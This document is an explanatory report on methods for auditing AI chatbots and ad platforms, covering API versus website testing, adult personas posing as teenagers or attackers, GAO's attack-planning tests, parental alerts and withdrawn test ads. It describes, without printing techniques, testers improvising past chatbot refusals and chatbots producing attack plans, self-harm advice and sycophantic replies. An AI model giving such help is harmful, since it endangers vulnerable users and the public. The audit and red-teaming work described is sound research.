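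They found that repeated runs disagreed in half of Gemini's combinations but only 5% of Claude's through the API, and describe this as a difference in how unstable the products are. Much of the difference follows from the success rates, though. The simulated user succeeded against Claude's API only once in 60 runs, so at most one of its 20 combinations could disagree. A product that fails about half the time can give mixed results in far more combinations. For an auditor, one refusal is weak evidence of safety, particularly for a product that often fails.

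The audit covered six of the bill's seven categories of harm. It left out child sexual abuse material because of the material's legal status. This is one of only two categories for which the bill requires removal within 24 hours, so the audit doesn't show how the chatbots handle some of the content that most concerns Canada's lawmakers.

### Real users get different answers

Both audits used new accounts with little or no history, but a regular user's chatbot may remember their job, their interests and what they asked last month. Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested how much this might matter in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. (Jennifer Wang led the 2026 benchmark study.) They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 questions and copied back the answers. The researchers then sent the same questions to the same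 models through the API, where each request started without any history.

Real users got more varied answers than the API returned on all nine questions that asked for recommendations. When asked to suggest companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API responses but only 35% of responses to real users, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice medical question, real users received all four answers, including some that never appeared through the API.

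This comparison can't prove that personal history caused the difference, because the users were also on the website, which adds hidden instructions and other layers. The researchers' second experiment gives better evidence about history because it used only the API. They invented ten users, added either a profile or some past conversations to each request, and asked 514 general-knowledge questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every invented user than in any of its runs without this information. On 23% of the questions, the invented histories led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that did not appear in ten ordinary runs.

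Adding a profile is therefore an easy way to make an API test more realistic, but the profile has to resemble those of real users. The invented profiles generally produced the most varied recommendations of the three methods tested, sometimes more varied than those real users received. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest checking invented users against real ones, and ask companies to share anonymised or synthetic profiles for this purpose. Recruiting real users is reasonable for questions about films and restaurants, but asking someone with an eating disorder to find out whether their own chatbot encourages it would be much harder to justify.

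### When an API test is enough

An API test is enough when the question is about the model that the API provides. Google released a new Gemini model while Steel and colleagues were still collecting data, so they repeated their API test on it. The overall success rate hardly changed, from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts to get self-harm material fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4, and successful attempts to get bullying messages aimed at children rose from 1 run to all 6. These are small numbers, but the researchers kept everything except the model the same. They could not have done that on Gemini's website, which was switching between two models.

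API results are also relevant to the many apps that other companies build on these models. Steel and colleagues describe the API as a safety floor for such apps. That holds if the developer adds nothing to the model, but a developer's own instructions can make it less safe, as xAI's did with Grok. An app's users may also ask different kinds of questions from those used in the tests. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that earlier studies of dialect bias had models judge people by their tweets, which is not what a shopper asks a shopping assistant to do. They tested Amazon's assistant, Rufus, directly and found that it gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English, especially when the questions contained typing errors.

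For claims about a public product, the API is most useful as a first stage. An auditor can try thousands of questions there and repeat a much smaller number on the website, which costs less and puts less burden on the live service. The smaller set should include some questions that the model handled well. An auditor who repeated only the failures would miss problems that appear only on the website, such as most of Claude Haiku's extra sycophancy.

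The API can't show how often the public product gives harmful answers, whether its age checks work or what it does with weeks of remembered conversation. To find out how Gemini's website responds to a 14-year-old, an auditor has to use the website with an account that appears to belong to a child of that age.

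## Test accounts that talk to public chatbots

In a persona test, an adult uses a sock-puppet account to talk to a public chatbot in character, for example as a 13-year-old girl or a man planning an attack. Graders then decide which replies were harmful. No real child sees the replies, but the tester has to read them, and usually the graders do too.

The tester needs a script. *ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026, used four teenage personas, each with a backstory, some opening messages and instructions for how the conversation should deepen. (The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.) One persona, Amara, is 14 and lives with an abusive father. She starts by talking about a break-up and later says she wants to end her life.

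The graders need a standard too, preferably one they set before seeing any replies. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed the institute's 390 mental-health prompts in advance and judged that 201 of them called for crisis help, such as a hotline number. Testers then recorded whether ChatGPT offered any. After OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers in August 2026, ChatGPT offered no crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, though it reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. At least three experts also rated the quality of the responses to each prompt. The institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed, so it is hard to tell how much those ratings depend on who gave them.

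### Undercover attackers from the GAO

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used personas to ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours each. Two chatbots helped plan a bombing meant to kill many people, and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid.

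GAO was asked to look into the malicious use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to one scenario. It labels them Platforms A to D in the results without identifying them, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from academic studies, the US standards institute NIST and the research organisation MITRE. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer, and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques.

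An audit limited to the prewritten prompts would have found nothing wrong with any of the chatbots. Improvising is closer to what a real attacker would do, but it makes the test hard to repeat because the result depends partly on the investigator's skill. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

GAO also decided in advance to end each test once the chatbot had given potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. This kept the investigators from collecting more dangerous material than the test required.

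They then checked the plans without carrying them out. They consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert on keeping the power on, visited places the chatbots had suggested, and found out whether buying the materials would alert the authorities. They could not verify every step because of safety concerns and lack of time. GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack would succeed.

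### Whether the safeguards failed

Every chatbot's safeguards refused requests, removed content or suspended accounts at some point. One company suspended GAO's undercover account after the test ended, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the following day. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were deliberate or errors.

OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or just under 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO says the chatbot helped to plan an attack. Both can be right, because OpenAI graded single replies, and a patient user can build a plan from replies that each look acceptable, or get what matters from the three that don't. GAO's measure is better for judging the danger to the public, because an attacker can use the plan no matter how many refusals came before it. OpenAI's count is more useful to engineers who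 want to find the replies that went wrong.

GAO ran only one test on each of the four platforms, which is too few to give a failure rate. All four produced a plan, so the result shows at most that determined people with no special knowledge of AI could get one. GAO says the chatbots added no new information but turned what already existed into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Bot Mutiny reports that the companies generally said they would keep improving safety, and according to Brinsa, they all pointed out that their products had changed since the spring.

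In an earlier test, chatbots helped would-be attackers much more readily. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN put 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings, to ten chatbots in late 2025. The researchers used two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* puts the rate of "actionable assistance" at roughly 75%. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases.

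The standard for failure was much lower than GAO's, though. In one example of assistance, ChatGPT gave a campus map to a user who had asked about school violence. A chatbot should not give a map to someone who has just talked about attacking a school, but a map is much less help to an attacker than a plan that a bomb squad commander considers workable. The 75% is therefore better evidence of whether chatbots notice a user's intentions than of how much they would help a competent attacker.

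### Following an alert to the parent

Some safeguards act outside the conversation. If a parent has linked their ChatGPT account to their child's, OpenAI may warn the parent when the child seems to be in danger. A tester who has only the child's account can't see whether the warning arrives. If the tester recruits a real parent, the warning may frighten them unless they are told about the test first, and a parent who has been told will be expecting the warning.

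In October 2026 the same campaign group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), avoided this by running both accounts itself. It set up four pairs of accounts, in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, each with one account for a supposed 13-year-old and one for a supposed parent. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the researchers linked the accounts at least a day before testing. They then asked the same 30 questions from each child account, starting a new conversation for every question. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

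The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They continued the other 71 conversations for up to 20 more minutes each, often giving the chatbot a different reason for the question. This brought the total to 98, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish child's account partway through, and CCDH counted that account's unfinished attempts as safe when calculating the 82%.

Meanwhile, the researchers watched the parents' inboxes and in-app notifications. The UK and Irish parents each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent later received another, saying OpenAI would temporarily pause the child's account. The US and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests.

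The main strength of the design is that the researchers controlled both accounts, so they could time the warnings, read them and establish that two never came, without alarming a parent.

The result is easy to misreport. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats CCDH's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". This is correct if each conversation counts as a case, since 120 conversations led to three alerts. But two of the four parents got a warning, and a parent who has been told that their child may be suicidal doesn't need a separate message about each conversation that afternoon. In addition, a third of the questions were about substance abuse, which OpenAI does not list among the subjects its alerts cover. The missing eating-disorder alerts are better evidence of a failure. OpenAI had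 said that its alerts would cover eating disorders, and the researchers judged half of the first answers on that subject harmful, but none of the four parents received an alert about it.

### Why some parents heard nothing

A few weeks earlier, the Youth AI Safety Institute had tried to find out what triggers an alert. Its researchers linked more than a dozen new child accounts to parent accounts and had the four personas talk openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. The new accounts produced no alerts, but older accounts that the institute had used for weeks of general mental-health testing produced a few.

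| Child accounts | Time in use | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, over a dozen free accounts (US) | Up to one hour | None |
| Institute, one account before the teen mode (US) | Several weeks | Two, after three hours and three days |
| Institute, one account after the teen mode (US) | Several weeks | Two, each within an hour |
| CCDH, free account in the UK | Up to four days | One, first within 15 minutes |
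| CCDH, free account in Ireland | Up to four days | Two, first within 15 minutes |
| CCDH, free accounts in the US and Canada | Up to four days | None |

The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious the child's latest message was. CCDH's later results make that doubtful, because its UK and Irish accounts were only days old.

OpenAI had a different explanation. When the institute sent it a draft of the assessment, the company replied that alerts work only after a parent and child have linked their accounts for about three hours, which it later added to its help pages. The institute found that it had linked some of its accounts for less than three hours, but the accounts it had linked for longer had produced no alerts either. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports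 that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process. The delay can explain some of the institute's missing alerts, but not CCDH's, because CCDH waited at least a day.

Location doesn't explain the pattern either, since the institute worked entirely from California and still received four alerts. Human judgement is another possible explanation. According to Brinsa, a small team of trained reviewers at OpenAI decides whether to contact a parent after the software flags a conversation. Outsiders can't tell whether the software missed the US and Canadian children or a reviewer saw their messages and decided against an alert, perhaps because ten crises in a row looked like a test.

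The tests show that a parent can't rely on the alerts, but not why. To find the cause, an auditor would need dozens of pairs, with country, subscription type and time since linking assigned at random. Even then, only OpenAI could say which conversations had reached a reviewer. Alerts do seem to have become faster. In an assessment from before the teen mode, Common Sense Media found that they frequently arrived more than 24 hours late.

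### False alarms

If the auditor controls the parent's account, a false alarm won't reach a real parent, but it will still reach the company's reviewers. They have to read the invented child's messages and decide whether she is in danger, which may delay their review of a real child's case. With 120 conversations the delay is probably tiny. Many thousands could burden a small team, so an auditor planning that many should spread them over a longer period.

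Personas who threaten other people are riskier. Moon (July 2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would also notify parents with linked accounts when their child broke its rules on violence. A tester who controls both accounts could receive that message harmlessly too. But a company that believes a user is about to hurt someone might call the police, and an auditor cannot receive that call in their place.

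Companies have good reason to take such threats seriously. According to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), OpenAI staff had flagged the ChatGPT use of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the company had banned the account. After a case like that, a company may accept many false reports to avoid missing a real attacker. If it reports a test persona, police could visit the tester, or a school the persona named could close for the day.

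GAO's federal investigators can quickly prove to the police that a threat was part of a test, and they run less risk of arrest when photographing bomb materials in a shop. A graduate student working from home can't count on either advantage. Warning the chatbot company beforehand would reduce the danger, but the company could then treat the account differently. It may be better to leave a dated test plan with a lawyer or university official who can answer the police at any hour. The tester can also use fictional targets, and should never name a real person. Fictional targets make a scenario slightly less realistic, because the chatbot has no real building or timetable to look up, but they rule out the worst kind of false alarm, one about a real person or place.

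### The people who read the replies

In an earlier CCDH test in 2025, ChatGPT wrote a suicide letter for a fictional 13-year-old girl. "I started crying," said the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. He had chosen to run the test and knew that the girl did not exist. Someone hired to do such work every day may have less choice and less idea of what to expect.

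The largest example is a Meta project called Cannes. WIRED reported in June 2026 that contractors for the project had posed as minors to rival companies' chatbots, using more than 45,000 prompts in one round. Meta defended the project, the rivals objected to it, and some of the contractors found the work distressing. A campaign group can at least argue that its testers' distress benefited the public, because it publishes their findings. A company that kept such results to itself would have a weaker case, even if it used them to make its own chatbot safer.

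The volume of testing affects the testers, who have to read the replies. An estimate based on 120 replies, with a failure rate around 40%, has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. Halving that margin would require four times as many replies. Estimating a single failure rate doesn't require 45,000 prompts. That many makes sense for comparing many chatbots on many subjects, but an auditor should be able to say which comparisons need them.

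Auditors can also spend many hours pressing a chatbot. CCDH's follow-up round allowed up to 20 minutes for each of 71 conversations, or nearly 24 hours of trying to get harmful advice for a child. Other auditors could protect against this by copying GAO's simple rule of stopping at the first feasible plan. They can also have software play the user and grade the replies, as the McGill team did. People then need to read only a sample to check the grading, though that sample should include the worst replies, where grading mistakes matter most.

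Testers also need to know beforehand what they may read, and to be able to refuse a subject or stop without losing pay. The psychiatrists who graded for the Youth AI Safety Institute work with suicidal teenagers professionally, but it is unusual to ask most other people to spend a day on such conversations.

### What to leave out of the report

A persona test produces material that could hurt people if the auditor published it in full. GAO kept both its techniques and the platforms' identities secret. CCDH removes harmful advice from the replies it prints. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a separate test, in which researchers used the account of an invented 13-year-old from Dublin to report harmful replies to OpenAI. Before starting, they switched off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. This kept the test conversations from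 becoming training material, but it also made the account's settings slightly different from the defaults a real child would probably have.

Which parts of a transcript are dangerous to publish depends on the subject. Instructions for self-harm can hurt a vulnerable reader directly, so the chatbot's answer is the part to remove. In a test of attack planning, the tester's messages may be just as dangerous as the answers, because others could copy them. The Youth AI Safety Institute printed a selection of its child personas' messages, including some that rephrased a request ChatGPT had refused. The messages show how explicit the personas were, but the institute could have shown that without the rephrased requests.

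Redaction also makes a result harder to check. Readers can't decide between OpenAI's count of three bad responses and GAO's judgement that the chatbots gave viable help, because they can't see the conversations. GAO partly makes up for this by having outside experts assess the plans. Similarly, auditors can show the full transcripts to a few independent specialists in confidence and publish how often the specialists agreed with the original grades. They can also send the transcripts privately to the company, so that it can repair the fault without anyone else learning how to exploit it.

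### How far an invented teenager resembles a real one

Companies often object that persona tests are unrealistic or out of date. Education Week (2025) reports that, after an earlier assessment by Common Sense Media, Meta said the testers had finished before it introduced important safety updates, and another company said the testers had ignored protections such as crisis hotlines and parental notifications. In response to CCDH's 2026 test, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and that the group had not applied its method consistently across AI products.

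OpenAI's point about consistency doesn't matter for checking the company's own promises, though it would if CCDH had used this test to call ChatGPT worse than its competitors. If OpenAI says it will warn parents about eating disorders, test accounts for two or three invented children are enough to show that it sometimes doesn't. The objection about ignored protections was a fair criticism of tests that looked only at a chatbot's replies, and the parent-linked accounts answer it well.

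The percentages are easier to challenge. CCDH chose its questions because they were difficult, and its testers kept going after ChatGPT had answered safely, so neither 41% nor 82% is the chance that an ordinary teenager gets harmful advice. Brinsa makes the same point. This limitation could matter in court. Newsroom America reports that Oregon has sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and that CCDH says its earlier research is helping the state's case.

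In the earlier research described in CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, 53% of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses were harmful, compared with 41% of its first answers in 2026. The difference doesn't show that ChatGPT is improving, because the 1,200 responses came through the API, which can behave quite differently from the website.

Persistence is less of a flaw in GAO's test because a real attacker would keep trying after a refusal and would probably have more than 12 hours. Some teenagers in a crisis also keep asking, but these tests can't show how many.

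An adult tester posing as a child can make a working safeguard look broken. OpenAI's age estimates depend on what users talk about and when they are active. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered some accounts as adults, told ChatGPT in conversation that the user was 13, and found that the accounts never switched to the teen mode. The institute treats this as a failure, and it may well be one, since the chatbot had acknowledged the stated age. But the testers were adults, and if they typed like adults and worked office hours, the software may have correctly classified them as adults.

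A new account that opens with a crisis is also unusual. The institute suspects that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months, and then mentions suicide for the first time, may be no better protected than its new accounts were. Parents should probably care most about this case, but the institute did not test it. Its accounts had either no history or weeks of conversations about mental illness. An auditor could test this case by using several accounts for two months of conversations about algebra, history essays and video games before introducing the first sign of trouble. Each account would take much longer to prepare, but the test would need very few harmful conversations, which would also spare the people who have to read them.

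## Test submissions withdrawn before publication

Unlike a chatbot's reply, which only the person typing sees, a published ad reaches strangers. To test whether Facebook would accept ads containing lies about Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, Amnesty International had to submit such ads, targeted at Brazilians of voting age, and make sure none were published.

Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a procedure that other groups had used for years. The auditor writes ads that plainly break the platform's rules, so that nobody can excuse an approval as a borderline decision. Amnesty modelled its ads on claims already circulating in Brazil, and one of them said that President Lula would steal the election. It used a research account to schedule the ads for a future date. Facebook's software looks for ads that may break the rules, and either software or a human reviewer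 makes the decision. Amnesty recorded the decisions and cancelled the approved ads before that date.

This works because Facebook reviews ads before it publishes them. It usually publishes ordinary posts at once and moderates them later, so a test post could reach people before the auditor had a result. Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’*, a report on a 2022 test in Ethiopia, says that Facebook claims to hold ads to an "even stricter" standard than posts. The report concludes that if Facebook can't detect hate speech in ads, it is even less likely to detect it in posts. That may be right, but a test with unpublished ads leaves out reports from readers, which can also alert Facebook to hate speech in posts.

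### Elections in Brazil and Germany

Amnesty submitted 15 ads, of which 14 were false and one was neutral and accurate. Facebook approved eight of the false ones. It rejected the other seven, including the neutral one, saying each seemed to be about politics, so the account holder had to confirm their identity first, a step Amnesty had deliberately skipped.

Facebook gave the neutral ad the same answer as the six false ads it rejected, so the rejections show only that it had recognised the topic, not that it had detected the false claims. A verified advertiser might have got those six ads approved too, so Facebook's check for false claims may have failed on anywhere from eight to all 14 of the false ads. The identity check also did badly, missing eight of the 15 election ads. A future test could include several harmless ads about voting and several about an unrelated subject, such as shoes,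 to show more reliably how much depends on the topic alone.

Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, the consumer campaign group Ekō submitted ten ads to Meta and X, some of which called for burning synagogues or gassing immigrants. Swindle reports in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* that X approved all ten and Meta approved five. Meta rejected the others because they might be political ads, not because they incited violence. Meta took up to 12 hours to approve an ad, whereas X scheduled the ads instantly. Instant scheduling leaves no time for human review, and X may not have examined the content at all by then. Ekō removed the ads before anyone saw them and sent its results to the European Commission, according to heise's *Before the election*.

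### The Global Witness series

Global Witness began its tests in March 2022 with eight ads in Burmese that incited violence against the Rohingya minority, and Facebook approved them all. The platforms have since changed their software, staff and rules, so these early results are a record of the past, but they show how much the outcome can vary with the country, the language and the company. The table gives the number of ads each platform approved in some of the later tests, with a dash where the group did not test the platform.

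| Test | Ads per platform | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 12 | 12 | – | – | – |
| US, October 2022 | 20 | 5, then 7 | 18 | 0 | – |
| South Africa, 2023 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Ireland, May 2024 | 16 | – | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| UK, 2024 | 4 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| US, September 2024 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Ireland, November 2024 | 28 | – | 11 | – | – |

The Ethiopian ads copied the text of 12 real Amharic Facebook posts, several of which amounted to calls for genocide. People had already reported all 12 posts, and seven were no longer on the site, so Facebook had probably judged some of the same text unacceptable before approving it in ads. Meta admitted the mistake. A week later Global Witness submitted two more examples, and Facebook approved both within hours.

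In Kenya that year, Facebook at first rejected Global Witness's English-language ads under its policy on grammar and profanity. The group corrected the grammar, removed the swearing and resubmitted them. Facebook then approved every one, although they still contained hate speech and calls to ethnic violence.

For the US midterm elections, Global Witness worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research team at New York University. The team's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* reports that they wrote ten ads in English and ten in Spanish, with false voting dates and similar lies. YouTube rejected all 20 and banned the channel that hosted them, but it approved all of a similar set of ads in Brazil. The two tests overlapped, so a later change in YouTube's software can't explain the difference.

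Facebook was less consistent. It approved three English ads and two Spanish ones in the first round, then two English and five Spanish ones in a second round two days later. For the second round, the researchers used a different account and posted from the US instead of the UK, so the account, the location or chance could explain the difference.

By 2024 some platforms were doing much better. Global Witness (2024) reports that TikTok and YouTube rejected all the ads it prepared for the British general election or suspended its accounts. The group says platforms tend to enforce their rules better in Europe and the US than in Africa, Asia and South America. One exception was Norway, where Global Witness reported in 2022 that Facebook had approved all 12 hateful or misleading ads, including three that quoted the manifesto of the mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik.

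Language may affect which ads are approved as much as geography does. Global Witness' *TikTok still approving election disinformation ads in Ireland* (2024) describes a test of the same 14 lies in English and Irish. TikTok approved three in English and eight in Irish, for which it had no dedicated moderators. In an English test six months earlier, it had approved all 16 ads. The later ads disguised some words by replacing letters with numbers, which should have made them harder to catch, so TikTok's checks in English had probably improved.

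### What a bare "approved" conceals

In South Africa, Global Witness and a local law firm, the Legal Resources Centre, wrote ten ads that called for violence against women journalists. They translated the ads into four languages and submitted all 40 versions to each platform. YouTube approved all 40 but gave 21 a "limited" status, meaning it considered them suitable for only some audiences. The group presented the results as evidence of "real and present failures in how AI is being used".

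TikTok gave a different explanation, saying that its software had correctly flagged the ads as likely violations but a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. If so, better software would not have changed TikTok's result, and the company needed to train or supervise its moderators better. The count would be 40 approvals out of 40 either way. Outsiders can't check TikTok's explanation, but they also can't conclude from an approval that the AI failed.

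According to Global Witness, TikTok said much the same about the Irish test of May 2024, but this time it blamed all 16 approvals on one moderator. If so, the approvals came from one person's repeated misunderstanding rather than 16 separate failures. It is still worrying that a single employee could let through so many false election ads. An auditor could submit the ads over several days to avoid depending on one reviewer.

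Auditors should also publish how long each decision took, because a very fast approval suggests that software made the decision. The Tech Transparency Project submitted ads aimed at teenagers with AI-generated pictures, including one of a boy holding an assault rifle among dead bodies. Futurism reports that most were approved in under five minutes.

An ad that is not approved can be just as hard to interpret. In the US test of September 2024, YouTube rejected four ads and paused the account pending proof of the researchers' identity. The researchers declined to provide it, so YouTube never reviewed the other four ads, according to Oremus (2024). Fortune (2024), however, reports that YouTube approved four ads but let none run. Some readers will also take "approved" to mean "published". El Destape's *Alerta de Amnistía en Brasil* (2026) reported that Facebook had spread 14 false ads, when Facebook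 had approved eight and published none. A table that separated ads rejected for their content, ads rejected for another reason, approved ads and ads never reviewed would prevent most of this confusion.

### How the companies reply

Companies often point out that the test ads never ran, but this is only because the auditors deleted them. Meta said of the Norwegian test, "These ads never went live," and TikTok said the same of the four ads it approved in the US in 2024. The fact that the ads never ran shows that the test was safe, but it is not evidence in the company's favour.

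Meta had a better answer for Ekō, saying that its systems had detected and disabled the advertiser's page before the company knew about the research. If disabling the page would have stopped the approved ads from running on their scheduled date, Ekō's count overstated Meta's failures. An auditor can check for later enforcement by waiting longer before withdrawing approved ads. In the 2022 US test, YouTube had rejected only half of the ads after a day, but all of them a few days later.

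The companies also say they check ads again after publication. TikTok told Global Witness that it may review an ad again once the ad reaches a certain number of views, if users report it, or as part of a random sample. The first two checks can begin only after people have seen the ad.

To test this defence, Global Witness let TikTok publish an ad that read "It's an election year!" This was harmless but broke TikTok's ban on all political advertising. The ad received over 12,000 impressions in less than an hour. In November 2024 the group submitted another ad, giving the true date of the Irish election, and TikTok published the Irish-language version. TikTok's later checks can therefore miss banned ads, but these were easy to miss because viewers had no reason to report them. TikTok might also check much more carefully for death threats.

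Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, extended the companies' argument, telling Oremus that many platforms don't screen ads for content violations before they run, so a withdrawn test mainly shows whether they can recognise a political ad. TikTok, however, says it reviews every ad before publication. If Harbath is right about a platform, its approval of an ad doesn't mean it has judged the content, and the public depends entirely on checks made after ads start running, which may come too late.

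Those later checks do remove many ads. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company took down over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. People may still have seen those ads. Kitson (2026) reports in *European Commission says Meta still allows millions of fraudulent adverts on Facebook* that on 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that millions of fraudulent ads had drawn billions of views in the EU.

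Meta's other standard reply is that the sample was too small. It said so about the 2022 US test and again about Amnesty's, as *Facebook falha em filtrar anúncio com desinformação eleitoral, diz ONG* (Moura, 2026) reports. Fifteen ads can't show how well Facebook handles ads in general, but the auditors were asking about ads that plainly break the rules, so the enormous number of ordinary ads that Facebook handles correctly is irrelevant. Twelve approvals out of 12 in Ethiopia are enough to show a serious gap in one language, though a difference of one or two ads between platforms means very little.

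Meta itself claimed more than the evidence supported. Around the 2022 midterms, Global Witness and the New York University team submitted ads containing death threats against election workers. YouTube and TikTok suspended the accounts, while Facebook approved 90% of the ads in English and 60% of those in Spanish. Meta called this a small sample too, but told Engadget that its ability to counter election threats "exceeds" that of its rivals (*Facebook failed to stop test ads from threatening midterm election workers*). It supported this only with figures and statements about how much it was spending on the problem.

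Withdrawn tests can also make a platform look safer than it is. Auditors generally use a new account with no connections, but a Reuters reporter who investigated scam ads on Meta in 2025 found that the company treats some advertisers more leniently. If a business buys its ads through one of Meta's official partner agencies, a person is supposed to review any ad the software flags before Meta removes it. For other advertisers, the software often removes flagged ads immediately. A scammer who works through an agency could therefore keep running an ad that an auditor could not.

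### What can still go wrong

The worst accident would be failing to delete an approved ad before it runs, which could happen if an auditor entered the wrong date or lost access to the account. The 12,000 impressions in Ireland show how far a forgotten ad could spread in an hour. Global Witness guarded against this by scheduling its Irish ads far in the future. A low spending limit would also help, and a second person should check the date and confirm each deletion.

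Deleting a test ad doesn't protect the platform's reviewers, who may already have read it. Somebody at TikTok apparently read and approved calls to kill women journalists. This work can harm moderators, and Global Witness regularly urges platforms to give them psychological support. Forty more ads probably add little to what a moderator sees in a week, but auditors can still avoid shocking pictures that the test does not need. The Irish ads were plain text on a coloured background. Ekō's included AI-made pictures of immigrants in a gas chamber, although the words alone broke the rules.

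The moderator TikTok blamed in Ireland also had to be retrained. New York University's ethics board did not count moderators as human subjects in either the October 2022 test or the one with death threats. US rules define a human subject roughly as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, and the auditors learned nothing about any individual moderator. Moderators who don't meet that definition can still be upset or disciplined because of a test. Auditors could ask the company not to punish individuals for decisions made during the test, but they can't make it agree.

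Account bans are more of a problem for the auditor. A ban can be a good sign, as when X halted all 16 Irish ads and barred the account from advertising. But a ban also ends the test, sometimes before the platform has reviewed every ad, and it may have more to do with the account than the ads. Facebook suspended only one of the three accounts used in the October 2022 test, and did so after the researchers had deleted the ads.

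### Which other decisions an auditor can take back

The same method could work for other AI systems that announce a decision before anyone acts on it. Insurance quotes are the best fit, because an insurer's website gives a price and nothing happens unless the customer accepts it. An auditor could request quotes for invented drivers who differ only in name or postcode, then decline them all. The insurer loses very little, though it might later use the false requests as data when setting prices. The auditor should not use a real person's details, because some quotes involve a credit check.

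Job applications are harder to withdraw in time. Software may rank an applicant within seconds, but employers rarely tell applicants their score. The auditor usually learns the result from an invitation or a rejection, and by then a recruiter may have shortlisted the test application in place of a real applicant. Turning down the interview saves the employer an hour but doesn't put that applicant back on the shortlist. The test would be safer if the employer showed the auditor the software's ranking before any recruiter used it.

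This method is poorly suited to benefit claims because a false claim can be a crime, staff may spend time investigating it, and an approval can start payments automatically. An auditor would need the agency's permission and a way to keep the false claim out of the real queue.

Some systems act as soon as they decide. A video feed shows its recommendation immediately, and a bank's fraud software may freeze an account the moment a payment looks suspicious. If an auditor's test froze a stranger's account, that person could be unable to buy food that evening, and cancelling the test payment might not unfreeze the account.

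## Harmless live tests and records of real use

An auditor who deletes an ad before it runs can learn whether Facebook accepts it, but not whom Facebook would have shown it to. To find that out, the auditor has to let the ad run, so it must not harm the people who see it.

### Job ads that anyone could answer

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads of this kind. They wanted to know whether Facebook would show a job ad mainly to men, or mainly to white people, when the advertiser had asked for neither. Facebook ran an automatic auction for each ad space, and the winner depended on the advertisers' bids and on Facebook's predictions of which ads would interest the user. If those predictions followed stereotypes, an ad for nursing jobs could go mostly to women without anyone having chosen that.

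The researchers advertised eleven jobs, including lumberjack, nurse, lawyer and taxi driver. Each job had five ads, four showing a Black or white man or woman and one showing no people. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and target audience, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. Large differences in who saw them therefore had to come from how Facebook handled their content.

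Facebook gave advertisers the gender of an ad's viewers but not their race. Ali and colleagues therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They targeted white voters from one group of areas and Black voters from another, then estimated the racial mix of each ad's audience from Facebook's figures on where people saw it. About 10% of viewers saw the ads outside these areas, so the researchers could not classify them.

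The lumberjack ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket job ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver job ads was 75% Black. In a similar test of housing ads, the audience ranged from 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property.

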